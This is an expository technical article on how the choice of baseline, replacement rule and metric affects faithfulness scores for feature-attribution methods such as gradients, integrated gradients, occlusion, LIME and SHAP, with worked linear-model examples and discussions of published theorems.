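# How the Choice of Baseline and Metric Biases Faithfulness Scores for Feature-Attribution Methods

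## Attribution methods, faithfulness scores and three meanings of "baseline"

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input, such as a pixel of an image or a word of a text, contributed to that output. Dozens of methods exist, and they often disagree. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

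The correct attributions for a large neural network are unknown, so researchers rank attribution methods with faithfulness scores. Most of these scores measure how much the model's output changes when the words that a method ranks highest are deleted or replaced. But the output also depends on what, if anything, replaces those words. Researchers call the replacement a "baseline", and they use the same word for two other things, each of which can also change which method scores highest.

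### Text classifiers and what an attribution looks like

A text classifier is a model that sorts texts into categories, such as film reviews into positive and negative. A neural network cannot calculate with words directly, so it first replaces each word or fragment of a word (a "token") with an embedding, which is a list of numbers (often several hundred) that the network has learned to associate with that token. A text of $N$ tokens becomes a sequence of embeddings, $x = [x_1; x_2; \dots; x_N]$. The model outputs a probability for each category. Below, $f(x)$ is the probability of the category that the model picked for the full text, usually called the model's confidence.

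Suppose a classifier labels the five-word review "A superb and moving film" as positive with confidence 0.95. (All numbers for this review are invented.) An attribution method might assign 0.25 to "superb", 0.14 to "moving", 0.04 to "film", and 0.01 each to "and" and "a". Many methods can also assign negative numbers, as they probably would to "dull" in a review that the model classifies as positive. Most faithfulness scores use only the ranking of these numbers, not their sizes.

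### How the methods compute their numbers

In the table, $\nabla_n f(x)$ is the gradient of the confidence $f$ with respect to the embedding of word $n$. Each entry is the rate at which $f$ changes as one number in that embedding changes. A reference input represents "no information", and a method measures the contribution of the actual words relative to it.

| Method | Score for word $n$ | Reference input? |
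|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $\lVert \nabla_n f(x) \rVert$ | No |
| SmoothGrad | $\lVert \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_n f(x+\varepsilon_k) \rVert$, where each $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise | No |
| Gradient times input | $x_n \cdot \nabla_n f(x)$ | Implicit: all zeros |
| Integrated gradients (IG) | $(x_n - x'_n)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_n f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))\,d\alpha$ | Yes: $x'$ |
| Occlusion | $f(x)$ minus $f$ of the text with word $n$ replaced | Yes: a filler for the word |
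| LIME | Coefficient of word $n$ in a linear model that imitates $f$ on randomly thinned copies of the text | Yes: a filler for missing words |
| Shapley-based methods | Average change in $f$ when word $n$ joins the words already present, over all orders of joining | Yes: a filler for missing words |
| Attention weights | Weight on word $n$ when the network mixes its words together | No |

The plain gradient takes little compute but reflects only how the function behaves near the input. Sarpong and Commey show how this can mislead with the one-variable function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. The output rises by about 0.993 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, but the slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.034, so the gradient gives a low score to a feature responsible for the whole output.

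Gradients also tend to be noisy. *SmoothGrad* (2017) reduces this noise by averaging the gradients of several noisy copies of the input. Some implementations average the signed gradients, and others average their absolute values. Sarpong and Commey point out that only the signed average is the gradient of a blurred version of the model.

Gradient times input implicitly uses the zero vector as its reference input. *Are Interpretations Fairly Evaluated?* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2020) derives the method by estimating how much the model's confidence would fall if one word's embedding became the zero vector. Approximating $f$ as linear near $x$ gives an estimated fall equal to $x_n \cdot \nabla_n f(x)$, which is only as accurate as the linear approximation.

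Integrated gradients replaces the one straight-line step with many small ones. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a reference input $x'$, move in a straight line to the actual input, and add up the gradients on the way, in practice at 20 to 300 points. For text they suggest the zero embedding vector as $x'$. In the example with the flattened curve this recovers the full 0.993. More generally the attributions always satisfy

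$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{IG}_n = f(x) - f(x'),$$

a property known as completeness. The invented attributions for the film review add up to 0.45, which is what IG would have to give if the model's confidence in "positive" were 0.50 on the reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference input on which the model's output is close to zero, so that the attributions divide up the output itself. DeepLIFT, a related method, also needs a reference input: it compares the activity of each unit in the network with its activity on the reference and passes the differences back to the words.

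Occlusion, LIME and the Shapley-based methods need no gradients, only the ability to run the model on altered texts. Occlusion alters one word at a time. LIME removes random subsets of words and fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players, which here are the words. Five words can arrive in 120 orders, and the score of "moving" is the average change in confidence when it arrives, taken over all of them. Computing this exactly requires the model's output on every subset of the words ($2^5 = 32$ subsets here), which is impractical for texts much longer than 20 words. A common approximation called KernelSHAP therefore samples subsets and fits a weighted sum, much as LIME does. All three methods require a definition of a "missing" word.

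Attention weights are a different kind of attribution. Many language models contain attention layers, which build a representation of the text by mixing its words in computed proportions, called attention weights. Sarpong and Commey summarise the objection to treating these weights as measures of importance, which is that very different weights can produce nearly the same prediction.

### Faithful is not the same as convincing

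An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects what the model used, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that confusing the two is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a predicted risk of reoffending together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on it because it is convincing, even though it doesn't accurately reflect what the model used.

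Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement should have no part in scoring faithfulness, since a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve users' performance does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, but the highlights would not show how the model reached any particular answer.

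The two properties also diverge in real data, though less dramatically. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. Attention weights agreed with those marks better than LIME did on five of the seven. But on all seven, removing LIME's top words lowered the model's confidence more than removing attention's top words, although the difference was under 0.02 on two datasets with weak classifiers. On this evidence, the classifier relied more on LIME's words, provided that a fall in confidence is a good measure of reliance. Nearly every score described next depends on that assumption.

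### The scores, worked through on five words

ERASER made two scores standard for text. Let $r$ be the words that a method ranks highest and $x \setminus r$ the text without them. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r).$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence falls when the top-ranked words are removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is how much confidence falls when only those words are kept. Lower is better, because a good selection should be enough for the model to reach the same answer.

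In the film review, the top two words are "superb" and "moving". Suppose the model's confidence is 0.55 when they are removed, leaving "a and film", and 0.90 on "superb moving" alone. Comprehensiveness is then $0.95 - 0.55 = 0.40$ and sufficiency is $0.95 - 0.90 = 0.05$, both fairly good. Either score is negative when the altered text makes the model more confident than the original did.

Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both scores, and a reader who misses this will mistake the worst method for the best. Sign conventions also differ for erasure scores in general. Liu and colleagues subtract the confidence before erasure from the confidence after it, so a successful erasure gives a negative number where ERASER's formula gives a positive one.

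Both scores require a decision about how many words count as "top". DeYoung and colleagues use the average length of the passages that annotators marked in each dataset. The alternative is to remove words step by step and look at the whole curve. For the review, with invented confidences again:

| Removed so far | Text left | Confidence | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | a superb and moving film | 0.95 | 0.00 |
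| superb | a and moving film | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| superb, moving | a and film | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| superb, moving, film | a and | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| all but "a" | a | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| everything | (empty) | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The average fall is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. The idea comes from image classification, where *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) proposed disturbing regions of a picture in order of relevance, and also in the reverse order as a check that irrelevant regions can go without much harm. For the five steps of the review the AOPC is $2.00 / 5 = 0.40$. That follows the formula of Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*. ERASER's formula also counts the starting point, where the fall is zero, which turns the same curve into $2.00 / 6 = 0.33$. (ERASER also removes words in batches, the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and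 50 per cent, so that long and short documents are comparable.)

*RISE* (2018), a paper on explaining image classifiers, introduced the deletion and insertion scores. The deletion score is the area under the confidence curve as the top-ranked features are removed, and lower is better. For the review, we can approximate it by averaging the confidences after each of the five removals, which gives 0.55, the original confidence of 0.95 minus the AOPC of 0.40. The insertion score is the area under the curve as features are added to an empty input, top-ranked first, and higher is better. If adding "superb", "moving", "film", "and" and "a" in turn gives confidences of 0.80, 0.90, 0.94, 0.95 and 0.95, the insertion score is about 0.91.

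Removing words from the bottom of the ranking upwards produces nearly the same texts as insertion, in reverse order. Edin and colleagues define sufficiency as the average fall along that route, which is 0.13 for the review, whereas the two-word version gives 0.05. Both numbers can legitimately be called the sufficiency of the same ranking on the same text. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that papers throughout the literature use one term for several quantities and several terms for the same quantity. For example, *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) uses "AOPC" for the fall in confidence after changing a fixed percentage of the top words, averaged over test examples. Most other papers would call this comprehensiveness, because it isn't averaged over steps.

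Some scores take the sizes of the attributions into account. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, pick random sets of features of a fixed size, replace the features in each set with a "baseline" value, and compute the correlation across sets between the summed attributions and the resulting change in output. A method scores well if the sets with the largest summed attributions also change the output most.

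### Three things called "baseline"

Separate names would help distinguish the meanings of "baseline", which even careful papers confuse. Liu and colleagues use the word both for the all-zero text from which IG starts and for the established methods that researchers compare a new one with. Bhatt and colleagues use it for the value that replaces removed features in their metric, but when discussing how to choose that value, they cite Sundararajan and colleagues' advice on the starting point of IG, which serves a different purpose.

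The *reference input* belongs to the attribution method. IG and its relatives measure from this point, and the choice of point can reorder the features before any metric is applied. Sarpong and Commey show this with the two-feature model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. Starting from $(0, 0)$, both features rise together, the slope for each equals the current value of the other, and IG gives each $\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \frac{1}{2}$. Starting from $(1, 0)$, only $x_2$ moves. The factor $x_1 - x'_1$ in IG is zero, so $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 1. The model, input and method are the same in both cases, but changing the reference turns a tie into a ranking with $x_2$ first. IG includes this factor for every model, so a word whose embedding coincides with the reference gets a score of zero, however heavily the model relies on it.

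The *replacement rule* is part of the metric. It determines what replaces a removed word: nothing, a zero vector, random noise, or a mask token, which is a special symbol that some language models learn to treat as a blank. In the film review example, suppose a second method ranks "superb" and "film" highest, while the original method ranked "superb" and "moving" highest. The example below uses invented confidences to show what could happen under two replacement rules.

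| Top two words | Confidence after deletion | Comprehensiveness | Confidence after masking | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb, moving | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| superb, film | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

The original method scores better with deletion and the rival scores better with masking, even though neither the rankings nor the classifier has changed. This can happen because the definition of comprehensiveness does not specify what "without" means. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) specifies it formally by including the distribution of replacements in the formula for AOPC. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations* reports every AOPC twice, once with the words deleted and once with padding tokens in their place.

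Insertion also has a replacement rule, and it matters more there because the curve begins with an input made entirely of filler. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) starts insertion from an all-black image and prefers deletion because it begins near the real image. The paper also notes that deletion gives better scores to maps that pick out a few regions sharply, and insertion to maps that spread their weight. In its experiments, different methods scored best on deletion and insertion.

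A text with many tokens replaced may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that the model's output may fall for that reason alone. The replacement rule may also be the same as a method's reference input, as it is when Edin and colleagues use the mask token for both.

In a table of scores, the *comparison method* is the rival or random ranking that an attribution method has to beat. On e-SNLI, an ERASER dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, attention weights had a sufficiency of 0.583 and gradients 0.472. Lower is better, so attention looks somewhat weaker than gradients. But a random ranking scored 0.487, so attention did worse than chance on sufficiency, which a comparison with gradients alone would not have shown. On comprehensiveness, attention did slightly better than chance (0.105 against 0.081).

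Researchers can also end up treating a comparison method as ground truth. In 2019 Jain and Wallace found that attention weights and gradients often ranked words differently, and concluded that attention may not provide meaningful explanations. Liu and colleagues object that this conclusion assumes gradients are right. When two methods disagree, either they measure different things or at least one is wrong, and the disagreement alone can't show which.

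### Three questions for one number

Researchers also use the same score to answer quite different questions. The most modest is which of several attribution methods best explains a given model. Researchers test every method on the same classifier and texts, so a model whose confidence falls easily raises all the methods' scores alike. The scores therefore share a scale, but the answer still depends on the replacement rule, as the table with the two rankings shows.

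Judging which of two models is better explained, for instance to test whether a new way of training makes a classifier easier to interpret, is harder because the classifier changes along with the explanation. A model may get a higher AOPC because the attribution method suits it or because its confidence drops sharply as soon as any important word is removed, and the score does not distinguish between these causes.

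Whether a single AOPC score is good depends on the highest value that any ranking could reach, as Edin and colleagues point out. On the same dataset, they found models for which that limit averaged 0.3 and 0.8, so a score of 0.25 could be close to perfect or rather poor. For the film review, if no subset of its words takes the confidence below 0.50, no ranking can have an AOPC above 0.45, and the 0.40 from the worked example is nearly as high as possible. DeYoung and colleagues report a random ranking next to every method, which gives a rough idea of what a bad score looks like on a given model but does not show the highest possible score.

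## What the mathematics shows about baselines, metrics and winning methods

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Although we know exactly how such a model works and can calculate its deletion scores by hand, the attribution method with the best score depends on the rule for replacing deleted features. Most derivations about faithfulness scores start with a linear model or approximate a more complicated model by a linear one.

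### A linear model worked by hand

Let $f(x) = w \cdot x + c$, with $d$ features. Replacing feature $i$ with the value $b_i$ lowers the output by

$$a_i = w_i(x_i - b_i),$$

and this amount is the same whether or not other features have already gone. (If $a_i$ is negative, the output rises.) Suppose we remove the features in some order and add up the outputs after each of the $d$ removals. The first fall lowers all $d$ of those outputs, the next lowers $d-1$ of them, and so on. Writing $a_{(k)}$ for the fall at step $k$,

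$$\text{deletion score} = d\,f(x) - \left[d\,a_{(1)} + (d-1)\,a_{(2)} + \dots + a_{(d)}\right].$$

A lower score is better, so the bracket should be as large as possible. By the rearrangement inequality, such a sum is largest when the largest numbers get the largest multipliers. The best order therefore removes features from largest $a_i$ to smallest.

IG gives exactly this ranking if its reference input is $b$. The gradient of a linear model is $w_i$ everywhere, so IG's attribution is $w_i(x_i - b_i)$. Occlusion and the Shapley-based methods give the same attributions if they fill in removed features from $b$. A method whose reference input equals the metric's replacement value therefore gets the best possible score, and a method with another reference can at most tie.

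With three features, weights $w = (3, 1, 2)$, input $x = (1, 4, 1)$ and $c = 0$, the output is 9. Replacing each feature separately with zero lowers the output by $(3, 4, 2)$, so feature 2 should be removed first. If the replacement values are $(0, 3, 0)$ instead, the decreases are $(3, 1, 2)$ and feature 2 should be removed last. The table shows the output after each removal and the sum of those outputs.

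| Ranking | Replace with (0, 0, 0) | Replace with (0, 3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| IG from (0, 0, 0): features 2, 1, 3 | 5 + 2 + 0 = **7** | 8 + 5 + 3 = 16 |
| IG from (0, 3, 0): features 1, 3, 2 | 6 + 4 + 0 = 10 | 6 + 4 + 3 = **13** |

Each version of IG scores higher than the other when the metric uses that version's reference input. Neither misdescribes the model. Feature 2 matters a lot when its value of 4 is compared with 0, but rather little when it is compared with 3.

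The same ranking removes the largest possible total at every step, so it also has the best comprehensiveness for any number of removed features, the best AOPC and, with the same replacement values, the best insertion score. This result also holds for logistic regression, which passes a linear score through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. The curve always rises, so the order that gives the lowest linear score also gives the lowest probability.

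However, insertion and deletion often use different replacement values. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) replaces removed pixels with zero for deletion and with a blurred copy of the image for insertion, which it describes as the standard for images. In a linear model, the best ranking for deletion then sorts pixels by $w_i x_i$, and the best ranking for insertion sorts them by $w_i$ times the difference between the pixel and its blurred version. A method that scores well on one metric and badly on the other may therefore still describe the model accurately.

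Using the same baseline for IG and a deletion test can also hide that IG ignores any feature equal to its baseline value. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give the example of a patient whose recorded blood sugar is zero. That level would be fatal, but IG with an all-zero baseline gives it no importance. A deletion test that replaces features with zero would not reveal this, because replacing zero with zero changes nothing.

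### Zero replacement, added noise and a slip in a proof

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of analysis to attribution methods common in image work. On a linear model, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad (with signed averaging) both return the weights $w_i$. Gradient times input, occlusion with a zero filler and IG from zero return $w_i x_i$. RISE, the source of the deletion score, is also an attribution method. It averages the model's output over random masks that leave feature $i$ visible, which gives $c + \frac{1}{2}(w \cdot x + w_i x_i)$ and so ranks features in the same order as $w_i x_i$.

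They state two propositions about the deletion score:

- If the metric replaces features with zero, gradient times input, IG, occlusion and RISE are optimal.
- If the metric adds random noise to the features, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal.

A corollary extends both to insertion.

The zero-replacement proposition is correct, as the derivation above shows. Its printed proof drops a minus sign, and the paper's formula for IG contains a stray factor of $\frac{1}{2}$, but neither error affects the ranking.

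The noise proposition is wrong as printed. Noise between 0 and 1 has an average of $\frac{1}{2}$, so adding it to feature $i$ changes the output by $+\frac{1}{2}w_i$ on average. Adding noise to the features with the smallest weights first, the reverse of the gradient's ranking, therefore gives the lowest deletion score. In the three-feature example, the gradient's order is 1, 3, 2, with an expected score of $10.5 + 11.5 + 12 = 34$, the worst of the six possible orders. The reverse order scores 32, and IG from zero scores 32.5.

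If the noise averages zero, the expected output stays at 9 throughout and every order scores 27. If the noise lies between $-1$ and 0, the gradient's ranking wins, scoring 20 against 22 for its reverse. This is because subtracting the same average amount from every feature makes each fall in expected output proportional to that feature's weight. IG from $(0, 3, 0)$ had the gradient's ranking in the earlier example for the same reason, since that baseline is the input with 1 subtracted from each feature.

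The link between noise and gradient methods also holds if the metric measures the absolute size of the change in output. Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ to a set $S$ of features in a linear model. The average absolute change is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i \in S} w_i^2},$$

which is largest when $S$ contains the largest weights, ignoring their signs. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, measured absolute changes in their tests on tabular data, and the gradient and SmoothGrad did best under Gaussian noise.

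So the slip changes which method wins under noise, but the best order still depends on the baseline. For the same model and input, the best order is 2, 1, 3 with zero replacement; 2, 3, 1 with noise between 0 and 1; and 1, 3, 2 with noise between $-1$ and 0.

### The simplest text classifier behaves differently

The features of a text classifier are words, each with a whole embedding, and the metric usually puts the same filler in place of every removed word. This matters for the linear argument. Consider a classifier that adds up the embeddings of all the words and applies one weight vector to the total:

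$$f(x) = w \cdot (x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_N) + c.$$

Replacing word $n$ with a filler embedding $m$ lowers the output by $w \cdot x_n - w \cdot m$. The term $w \cdot m$ is the same for every word, so it cannot change their order. Zero vectors, mask tokens and deletion therefore all lead to the same best ranking. The reversal in the invented film-review example, where one ranking won with deletion and the other with masking, could not happen.

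For this classifier, then, the choice of fixed filler does not bias the comparison between two rankings. The choice of method still matters. The plain gradient has the same length for every word and so cannot rank them, while gradient times input finds the best order. If changing the filler reorders methods on a real text classifier, the cause must be something this model lacks, perhaps sensitivity to word order, interactions between words, or erratic behaviour on texts full of filler.

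### Three definitions of importance

The metric can favour a method even when the replacement value stays fixed, because methods also rely on different definitions of importance. Liu and colleagues define importance by the most damaging change to an input, within some limit. They consider three kinds of change, each of which leads to a group of attribution methods and a metric.

| Permitted change | Methods | Implied metric |
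|---|---|---|
| Shift all embeddings by a small total distance | Gradient, SmoothGrad, iterative gradient | Fall in confidence after the shift |
| Set up to $s$ word embeddings to zero | Gradient times input, IG | Fall in confidence after zeroing the top $s$ words |
| Block up to $s$ attention weights | Ranked attention weights | Fall in confidence after blocking the top $s$ weights |

**Small shifts.** Here the task is to find a shift $h$, no longer than $\epsilon$, that makes $f(x - h)$ as low as possible. Close to $x$,

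$$f(x - h) \approx f(x) - h \cdot \nabla f(x).$$

Of all shifts $h$ of the same length, the one along the gradient makes $h \cdot \nabla f(x)$ largest. Its component for word $n$ has a length proportional to $\lVert \nabla_n f(x) \rVert$, the score that the plain gradient method gives the word. SmoothGrad follows if one assumes that the model's output is noisy and averages several gradients to get a better estimate. The iterative gradient method takes many small steps, recalculates the gradient after each, and pulls the result back whenever it moves further than $\epsilon$ from the original text. The matching metric is $f(x) - f(x - h)$, which is computed without deleting any words.

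**Erased words.** Now the permitted change is to zero the embeddings of a set $S$ of at most $s$ words. Gradient times input is a linear estimate of the fall from zeroing one word. These estimates add up across words, so the best choice is the $s$ words with the largest values. The matching metric is the actual fall, which is comprehensiveness with the zero vector as the replacement.

In Liu and colleagues' derivation of IG, the path runs from the full text to the text with the words in $S$ erased, and all other words stay as they are. Standard IG shrinks every word towards zero together, and this is also the version that they run in their experiments. The two can disagree when features interact. Take

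$$f(x) = x_1x_2 + 0.7x_3$$

at the input $(1, 1, 1)$. Erasing feature 1 alone lowers the output by 1, as does erasing feature 2 alone, and erasing feature 3 lowers it by 0.7. But standard IG from zero splits the product equally and gives $(0.5, 0.5, 0.7)$. It ranks feature 3 first, which is the worst choice if the metric erases one feature.

**Blocked attention.** In an attention model, one can set individual attention weights to zero without changing the input words. Liu and colleagues block the $s$ largest weights this way. This is a weaker link than the other two, since a large weight can fall on a word that counts against the predicted category, and blocking it would make the model more confident in its prediction.

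The links between methods and metrics are approximate. The gradient solves the small-shift problem exactly only if the model is linear or the shift is vanishingly small, and gradient times input solves the erasure problem exactly only if the model is linear along the path from the input to zero. In Liu and colleagues' tests on text classifiers, each group of methods still tended to do best on its own metric.

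### Infidelity puts the perturbations in the formula

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, propose a score that makes the choice of perturbation explicit. Let $I$ be a random change, which the metric subtracts from the input, and let $\phi$ be the vector of attributions. The infidelity of $\phi$ is

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^\top \phi - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\right)^2\right].$$

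When a perturbation $I$ is subtracted from the input $x$, the attributions $\phi$ predict that the model's output will fall by $I^\top\phi$. The actual fall is $f(x) - f(x-I)$. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better. Unlike a deletion score, it depends on the sizes of the attributions as well as their order.

Finding the best $\phi$ is an ordinary least-squares problem, with the changes $I$ as the inputs and the falls as the values to predict. The solution is

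$$\phi^* = \left(\mathbb{E}[II^\top]\right)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\left[I\,\big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\right],$$

provided that the matrix $\mathbb{E}[II^\top]$ has an inverse. Both factors depend on how $I$ is distributed, so the best attribution changes with the perturbations. Yeh and colleagues show that several familiar methods are optimal for particular choices:

- If $I$ is a tiny change to one feature at a time, $\phi^*$ approaches the gradient.
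- If $I$ sets one feature at a time to zero, $\phi^*$ multiplied by the input is occlusion.
- If $I$ sets random subsets of features to zero, with certain weights for subsets of different sizes, $\phi^*$ multiplied by the input is the Shapley value.
- If $I$ is always the full difference between the input and one reference input, then $\phi$ is optimal whenever its products with that difference satisfy completeness, as the attributions of IG and DeepLIFT do.

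For example, take $f(x) = x_1^2 + 1.5x_2$ at $(1, 1)$. The gradient is $(2, 1.5)$ and ranks feature 1 first, while occlusion with zeros gives $(1, 1.5)$ and ranks feature 2 first. If the metric picks one feature at random with equal probability and sets it to zero, occlusion has an infidelity of 0 and the gradient has 0.5. If it instead lowers the chosen feature by 0.1, the gradient has an infidelity of 0.00005 and occlusion has 0.00405, 81 times as high.

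In the last case in the list, the matrix has no inverse if the metric uses only one perturbation, so many attributions tie. In the example, setting both features to zero lowers the output by 2.5, so $(2.5, 0)$ and $(0, 2.5)$ both have an infidelity of zero. Both also satisfy completeness, but they attribute the whole drop to different features.

For a linear model, the weights $w$ predict the effect of every perturbation exactly, so their infidelity is zero whatever perturbation distribution the metric uses. The deletion score still depends on the baseline because it uses only the order of the attributions, and no single order is right for every baseline. For a non-linear model, changing the perturbations can also change which attribution has the lowest infidelity.

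Comparing methods on this score requires first converting their attributions to the same units. Yeh and colleagues distinguish attributions that estimate a rate of change, such as the gradient, from those that estimate a total change, such as gradient times input, and advise comparing methods only within each kind.

### Rankings made to win

One can search directly for the ranking that scores best on a metric, rather than choose among existing methods. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, say that an explanation "solves" a metric if no other explanation of the same input scores higher. They prove that occlusion already solves two metrics for text. The first is the rank correlation between the attributions and the fall in confidence from deleting each word alone. Occlusion uses those falls as its attributions, so the correlation is 1 by definition.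 The second is whether deleting the top-ranked word changes the predicted category. With two categories, the word that causes the largest fall in confidence is always the best choice. With three or more, the proof needs an extra condition, because deleting a word that causes a smaller fall may raise another category enough to change the prediction.

Zhou and Shah also make the converse argument that for any attribution method, some metric ranks it first, such as closeness to that method's own output. Ranking first on a metric is therefore evidence for a method only if there is an independent reason to care about that metric.

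For comprehensiveness and sufficiency they use a beam search, which builds a ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step. They ran it on a sentiment classifier, aiming for high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency together. These are the average falls in confidence as words disappear in ranked order:

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.218 |
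| Gradient | 0.327 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 |
| IG from zero embeddings | 0.525 |
| SHAP (Shapley-based) | 0.612 |
| LIME | 0.682 |
| Beam search | 0.740 |

Zhou and Shah looked for signs that such a search finds rankings that exploit the metric and reveal little about the model, but found no strong evidence of this.

Occlusion's result is interesting because occlusion and the metric both delete words outright. The linear model would lead one to expect a perfect score, but occlusion came slightly below IG, which uses a different baseline. Redundant words could be part of the reason. Consider a model with the output

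$$f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.1x_3$$

at $(1, 1, 1)$, where features 1 and 2 do the same job. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so occlusion gives $(0, 0, 0.1)$ and removes feature 3 first. With zero replacement its deletion score is $1 + 1 + 0 = 2$. The Shapley values are $(0.5, 0.5, 0.1)$, which lead to the order 1, 2, 3 and a score of $1.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.2$. Both methods use the same filler as the metric, and one does far better than the other.

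The same example gives reason to doubt a claim about large language models. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), Value Zeroing should in theory be the upper bound on insertion and deletion tests that use changes in probability, because it directly measures how zeroing features affects the prediction. If Value Zeroing zeroes one token at a time, this is a good argument for the first step of the test, but it doesn't cover later steps, when the metric has removed several tokens that may have been redundant with one another.

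Møller and colleagues optimise the area under the insertion curve directly by training a second network to produce the rankings. They also give a condition under which one ranking is best at every step: the best set of $n$ features must always be contained in the best set of $n+1$. Linear models satisfy this condition, but $\max(0.6x_1,\ x_2x_3)$ does not. At $(1, 1, 1)$ with zero replacement, the best single feature to keep is feature 1, which gives 0.6, but the best pair is features 2 and 3, which give 1. The order 1, 2, 3 has the largest area (outputs of 0.6, 0.6 and 1), but its first two features are not the best pair. So even a ranking with the highest possible insertion score may fail to identify the best set of features of a given size.

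### What the general theorems prove

Several theorems about attribution have names that suggest the whole enterprise is hopeless. They prove narrower things.

Han and colleagues show that eight methods, including LIME, occlusion, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and IG, all fit a linear model to $f$ around the input. The methods differ in where they sample and how they measure the error. Gradient methods such as SmoothGrad add noise to the input, IG scales the whole input towards zero, and occlusion and LIME switch features off.

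Let $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the smallest worst-case error that any model in a simple class $\mathcal{G}$ (here, the linear models) can achieve over all inputs. Their "no free lunch" theorem is that however well an explanation fits $f$ in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. It holds because every model in $\mathcal{G}$ has an error of at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ somewhere, and one can draw a neighbourhood around that point.

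The theorem does not show whether texts with mask tokens, or images with black patches, form such a neighbourhood, and it does not cover rankings. If $f$ is linear, then $d(f, \mathcal{G}) = 0$ and the theorem is vacuous, although deletion scores still depend on the baseline. The theorem supports the general idea that an explanation can be accurate for some perturbations and poor for others, but it does not imply the linear-model result or follow from it.

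Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether users can infer from attributions how a model behaves near an input. For example, a user might look at an attribution to decide whether raising one feature slightly would raise or lower the output. The user's probability of choosing correctly has one worst case over all models where the output would rise, and another over all models where it would fall. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that these two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, which is the total the user would get by tossing a coin.

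The theorem has four main conditions:

- The attribution method satisfies completeness.
- It is also "linear", which here means that if the model is a sum of separate one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. IG and SHAP satisfy both conditions.
- The reference inputs include some that lie outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

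An example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Let the reference be 0 and the input 1, and compare $f(x) = x$ with $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$. Both functions equal 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so completeness forces an attribution of 1 in both cases. The attribution is the same even though, at the input, $f$ has a slope of 1 and $g$ has a slope of $-1$. It does exactly match the drop in output when a metric replaces the feature with 0, since both outputs then fall by 1. The theorem is therefore compatible with IG getting a perfect deletion score, but it shows that such a score would be no guide to the effect of small changes.

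The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove reliably detects whether a model is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in a feature. Sarpong and Commey therefore describe the result too broadly when they say it shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. It is also a worst-case result, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets and found that SHAP and IG were close to chance in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better on images.

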